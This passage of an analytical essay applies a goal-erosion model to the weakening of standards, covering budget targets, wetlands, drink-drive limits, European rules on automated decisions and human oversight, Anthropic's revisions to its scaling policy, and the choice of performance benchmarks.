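| 100 | 95.0 | 81.3 | 67.5 | 48.8 |
| Settles at | 95 | 80 | 50 | Never settles |

Giving the fixed standard any weight eventually stops the decline, but at a weight of 0.05 or less, performance reaches zero first. The benefit of a small weight also appears slowly. After ten years, performance with a weight of 0.1 is only 0.2 points better than with a freely floating goal, and after a century it is 19 points better. Someone who checked in the first decade might reasonably conclude that the standard made no difference.

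Extra pressure also does more harm when the weight is lower. Each additional point of yearly pressure lowers the final level by 5 points if the goal is fixed, 20 points if the weight is 0.25, and 50 points if it is 0.1. At a weight of 0.1, doubling the pressure would reduce performance to zero.

A floating goal can also turn a temporary pressure into a permanent loss. If the anchor has any weight above zero, performance returns to the standard once the pressure ends, though the recovery can be very slow. In the long run, the remaining loss halves every 26 years at a weight of 0.25 and every 68 years at 0.1.

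A best-performance benchmark works like a fixed goal that can rise. If the record is 100, performance settles d/k below it, at 95. If extra staff lift performance to 103 for a year, the goal becomes 103, and performance later settles at 98. The benchmark works only while people accept the record as a fair measure. If they start to dismiss it as a fluke, they give it less weight, and performance slides much as it would under a weakened fixed standard.

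### What keeps the weight up

The model treats w as a constant, but in practice it depends on who can change the standard and who has to meet it. Congress had to meet the American deficit targets and could also rewrite them, so every miss gave it a reason to do so. According to The Systems Thinker, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets were supposed to be protected from the pressures that had raised earlier ones. The 1985 act required a balanced budget by 1991. In 1987 Congress moved the date to 1993, and in late 1990 it replaced the targets with limits on spending. The deficit in 1991 was about $269 billion.

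The goal of "no net loss" of wetlands lasted longer, but people could change what it meant. By the time Meadows complained in 1991 that President Bush had dropped the goal, the Bush administration had proposed a narrower definition of a wetland. Under that definition, the goal could have kept its wording while a large part of the remaining wetlands lost protection. The administration met widespread objections and never adopted the definition, and President Clinton endorsed the goal in 1993. Government surveys found that losses fell from about 290,000 acres a year between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s to under 60,000 a year in the following decade.

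The US goal of no net loss of wetlands seems to have slowed the loss, though other laws and changes in farming probably contributed. In 2006 the government announced the first net gain on record, but only by counting new ponds as replacements for marshes and swamps. About 670,000 acres of vegetated wetlands disappeared between 2009 and 2019, according to the survey for that period, and in 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed federal protection. The 2006 count shows that a standard needs a stable definition as well as stable wording.

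Meadows objected to a national rule for closing beaches, but the results were not what she feared. In 2000 Congress required coastal states to adopt limits on bacteria at least as protective as the federal ones, and paid for testing. States that had closed no beaches because they did not test for pollution now had to. Closures and warnings increased, partly because of the extra testing. The federal limit for sea water, 35 enterococci (gut bacteria) per 100 millilitres, dates from 1986, and the government recommended it again in 2012. But the limit allows for some illness among swimmers, so Meadows was right that it was a minimum rather than a goal.

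Britain's drink-drive limit is a clearer example of a standard that held for decades. In 1967 Parliament made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, and England and Wales still had that limit more than half a century later. Deaths in drink-drive crashes in Great Britain fell from about 1,640 in 1979 to about 260 in 2021, though safer cars and roads account for some of the fall. Police can measure a breach at the roadside, and drivers cannot change the limit themselves. Attitudes also moved towards the limit, and many people are now ashamed of a habit that was once common.

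Even so, enforcement weakened while the limit stayed the same. Police in England and Wales carried out less than half as many breath tests in 2019 as in 2009, and deaths stopped falling after about 2010. In the model, this is a fall in k, the strength of correction. If k halves, the gap between performance and the standard doubles, even if nobody lowers the standard or gives it less weight.

People can also hold a standard in place by force, but only as long as they have the power. Meadows describes how Romania banned most abortions in 1967 to raise its birth rate. The rate jumped, then fell nearly back to its old level as people resorted to dangerous illegal abortions. The ban was the first law the new government repealed after the dictatorship fell. Sweden had the same worry in the 1930s but chose a goal that parents shared, that every child should be wanted and well cared for. A rule that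 an officer must decide every benefit claim conflicts with the department's budget and, if the wait is long, with claimants' interests too. More people might willingly defend a rule that nobody should lose their income through an unchecked mistake.

Some countries have a legal rule against lowering environmental protection, known as non-regression. France wrote it into its environmental code in 2016, requiring that protection constantly improve in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. In 2017 its highest administrative court used the rule to annul part of a decree that had exempted some sports and leisure developments from environmental assessment.

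The French principle binds ministers but not parliament. In 2020 parliament let sugar-beet growers resume using neonicotinoids, insecticides that France had banned to protect bees. The exemption ended after the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023, in a Belgian case, that member states could not authorise seeds treated with insecticides that the EU had banned for that use. A court outside French politicians' control had more effect on the outcome than France's own promise not to go backwards. But distance from politics only makes a standard hard to change, and courts can also lower protection, as the American wetlands case shows.

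### European rights to human involvement

Europe has a fairly old legal standard for human control. A French law of 1978 barred officials and companies from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on an automated profile. The EU adopted a broader rule in 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced that rule in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

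The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. When a law authorises the decision, it must include suitable safeguards. British benefit claims come under that exception because the Social Security Act allows a computer to decide. A claimant therefore had a right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but not to have an officer make the original decision.

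The word "solely" is the weakest part of the rule, since an institution could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. In December 2023 the Court of Justice made this harder, which strengthened people's protection without any change to the text. It ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

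British and European lawmakers have since moved the other way. The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies and government departments may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and offer human intervention on request. The stricter rule remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The wording of the British change suggests a reasoned revision, because it keeps safeguards while dropping a near-ban. But the change also brought the law closer to existing practice, as a floating goal would. Knowing whether Parliament had evidence that people fared well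 under automated decisions would help tell these explanations apart.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a standard for the quality of oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

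These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The text of Article 14 survived, so lawmakers can fairly say that they have not lowered the goal.

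A delay still matters in the model, because a standard that does not yet apply has little weight. Departments can spend the extra sixteen months dismissing officers and getting used to software, and the loss of staff will make the standard more expensive to meet when it applies. The Act also generally exempts systems already in use on the starting date unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A later start can therefore let more private systems avoid the duties. The postponement is a sign of trouble but not yet of erosion, and a second postponement for the same reason would be much stronger evidence of erosion.

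### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies can hold themselves to fixed standards too. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its ability to follow its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in a version archived in April 2025, has a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

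On 24 February 2026 the company removed the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high.
- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and governments had acted slowly on safety.
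- One company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes its top level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

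Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now thought such commitments worthless. Others questioned whether Anthropic had promised to pause alone. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant noted that earlier writing about such commitments also discussed escape clauses. Versions from October 2024 did let the company lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the new policy describes the old one as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", so by the company's own account it gave up an absolute standard.

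Under the replacement, the company separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay its most capable models if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The promise doesn't cover the case in which rivals are close behind and less careful. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so this case may be the usual one.

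Meadows would probably recognise this as escalation, a trap in which each competitor sets its goal by what the others do. In the model, suppose that several similar companies each aim for the average safety of the rest. Since they all perform alike, each is in effect aiming for its own recent performance, and safety falls at all of them as fast as it would under a floating goal. The recommendations for the industry are meant to provide a fixed standard, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting them unilaterally. Meadows offers two ways out of escalation: a competitor can unilaterally stop competing, if it can survive the others' short-term advantage, or the competitors can negotiate limits. Anthropic is betting that it could not usefully stop on its own and should work for negotiated limits.

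The February change was abrupt and public, but the policy had already changed in smaller ways. The table lists some changes that loosened or clarified it, using the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026) and the changelog of the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Date | Change | Reason that the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests of models every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and the last round had been three days late |
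| March 2025 | No more duty to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level did not warrant it |
| February 2026 | No more pledge to hold back models regardless of rivals | Unclear tests, politics, and requirements beyond one company's reach |
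| April 2026 | New text stating that the company remains free to pause | Clarification |
| July 2026 | Threshold for automated research not crossed if overall AI progress stays constant, even if it would be far slower without AI | The trend might continue without accelerating |

Each reason is plausible, and an outsider who compared each version only with the previous one might find little to object to. The October 2024 change most resembles goal erosion, since the company missed a deadline by three days and then doubled the interval. The insider exclusion came in the same month the company first applied that security standard to a model. But the policy also became stricter in places, adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, regular public reports on risk, and a power for the company's independent trust to request outside reviews.

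The new policy also contains a rule against goal erosion. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and says it will "strive to avoid" lowering one simply because it can't meet it. It keeps old goals in a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One was to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards that matched all the outside researchers it pays to look for them. The company reported reaching this goal in October 2026, nearly three months before the target date. This is a good sign, but the company chose goals it thought achievable and judged the result itself.

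None of the versions from April to July restored the old pledge, though the July text says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. In November, Amodei (2026) still opposed a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Yet the company was already restricting itself more than the policy required. It raised the safety and security standards for training its next model, which caused the delay to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

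The events of 2026 are therefore hard to read as a simple decline. The company weakened its written standard, but nine months later it acted more strictly than the new version required. A voluntary delay protects people only while the company chooses it, and the company had just gone public, which adds to the pressure against delay. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block training as well as release. Such a law would give control of the standard to people who do not have to meet it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy framework for the pace of development.

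Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that in October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the old pledge's removal in a list of criticisms. Amodei replied with sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model. Eight months is a short test of memory, but people who follow AI policy still had the 2023 pledge as a reference point, and newcomers can easily find it in the company's archive of old versions.

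### Oversight on paper

A standard may protect very little even if nobody lowers it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software. He argues that people mostly can't provide this oversight, because they defer to the software's bad advice, override its good advice, and don't reliably notice errors or bias. He also argues that the policies make things worse, because governments can use them to justify adopting flawed software and then blame the overseers when it fails.

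A department can keep a promise of human review while the review becomes meaningless. The invented department receives a million requests a year. A capable employee working 1,600 hours a year could properly decide 4,400 of them, spending about 22 minutes on each. If only 60 employees remain and they must look at every request, they have under 6 minutes for each. The log still records that a person reviewed 100 per cent of requests, so it shows no change in human control.

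Green's remedy is to require an agency, before it adopts software, to justify using it for the decision in question and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Oversight would be judged by what the reviewers achieve, such as the share of planted errors they catch, rather than by whether a person is present. Article 14 goes some way towards this by requiring *effective* oversight, though much depends on how strictly regulators test it.

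Defenders of fixed standards also need the public to care about human involvement. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of systems for issuing work visas or parking permits. The systems varied randomly in how much of the decision the computer made, from 25 to 100 per cent, and in accuracy, cost, the right to appeal and other features.

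Human involvement had only a small effect on people's preferences compared with accuracy and cost. For visas, and for parking permits where officials had little discretion, people preferred systems in which humans made 75 per cent of the decision. Where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred to limit the human share to 25 per cent, perhaps because they did not trust officials to use discretion fairly. People were also more accepting when they could appeal and when there was openness about how the system worked. The experiment included no human-only option, so it can't show how many people would have insisted on one, and it took place before the Swiss survey found growing support for human-only decisions.

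Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of systems that were inaccurate, expensive or secretive, but found little evidence that it did. This is mildly reassuring about one of Green's fears. If the result holds more widely, a department can't easily win public acceptance of bad software by involving a person in its decisions. The result is less informative about lawmakers, who may still approve a system because the plan mentions a human reviewer.

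### Frozen mistakes

A standard that is hard to erode is also hard to correct. In 1865 Parliament required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. This strict rule of human control was reasonable when the vehicles were heavy steam engines that frightened horses. Parliament relaxed it in 1878 but still required a walking attendant for light vehicles until 1896, a decade after inventors on the Continent began building motor cars.

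The drink-drive limit has a milder version of the same problem. Most European countries now set the limit at 50 milligrams or less, and Scotland adopted 50 in 2014. England and Wales kept 80, so a limit that had once raised standards came to look lax. Meadows's benchmark would have prevented this only if someone had compared the limit with the best results elsewhere.

One reply is that a standard can stay the same when performance falls and still be revised for other reasons. The French principle of non-regression allows for new scientific knowledge, and Anthropic's safety goals may change as its understanding of risk improves. In both cases, evidence about harm is a good reason to change the standard, but failing to meet the standard is not. A law on automated benefit decisions could follow the same rule. It could require officers to decide claims until an independent trial showed that software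 made fewer mistakes for every kind of claimant, and then require Parliament to vote on the change.

This distinction is not always easy to apply. Anthropic's reasons for its change in February were mixed. The ambiguity of the tests is evidence about risk, while the difficulty of meeting the requirements on its own is closer to an expected failure. The Systems Thinker warns against keeping a goal for its own sake, and a promise that would have made the world less safe would not have been worth keeping. But every company could use the argument about careless rivals to justify lowering its own standard.

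### Records that make bad targets

If results vary by chance, a best-performance benchmark partly reflects luck. Suppose a department's yearly results average 90, with a standard deviation of 3 points. After 40 years, its best result will be about 96.5 on average, even though the department has not improved. Staff who miss the target nearly every year may stop taking it seriously. Using the average of the five best years instead would lower the target to just under 95 and make it depend less on one lucky year.

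The best results on different measures may also be impossible to combine. For example, a department may have checked claims most thoroughly in 1998, when claimants waited ten weeks, and decided them fastest in 2028, when nobody checked them. A benchmark that combined the two would set a standard the department had never met.

A record performance is sometimes a sign of harm. In 1968, boats caught about 810,000 tonnes of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, the highest catch ever and far more than the stock could replace. The stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Aiming to repeat the record catch would have hastened the collapse. Managers would have cut fishing decades earlier if their goal had been the largest known stock size.

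The choice of measure is just as important for human control. If the measure is the share of claims that officers decide, the best performance is the 100 per cent from before the software arrived, so the benchmark rules out every handover, however beneficial. A benchmark based on mistakes allows handovers that reduce them. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the record would be the 190 mistakes made when officers kept only the complicated claims, so the department could not hand those over too. But once software became better than officers at complicated claims, the same benchmark would favour removing the last officer. Someone who values human decisions for reasons other than accuracy would need a separate standard to protect them.
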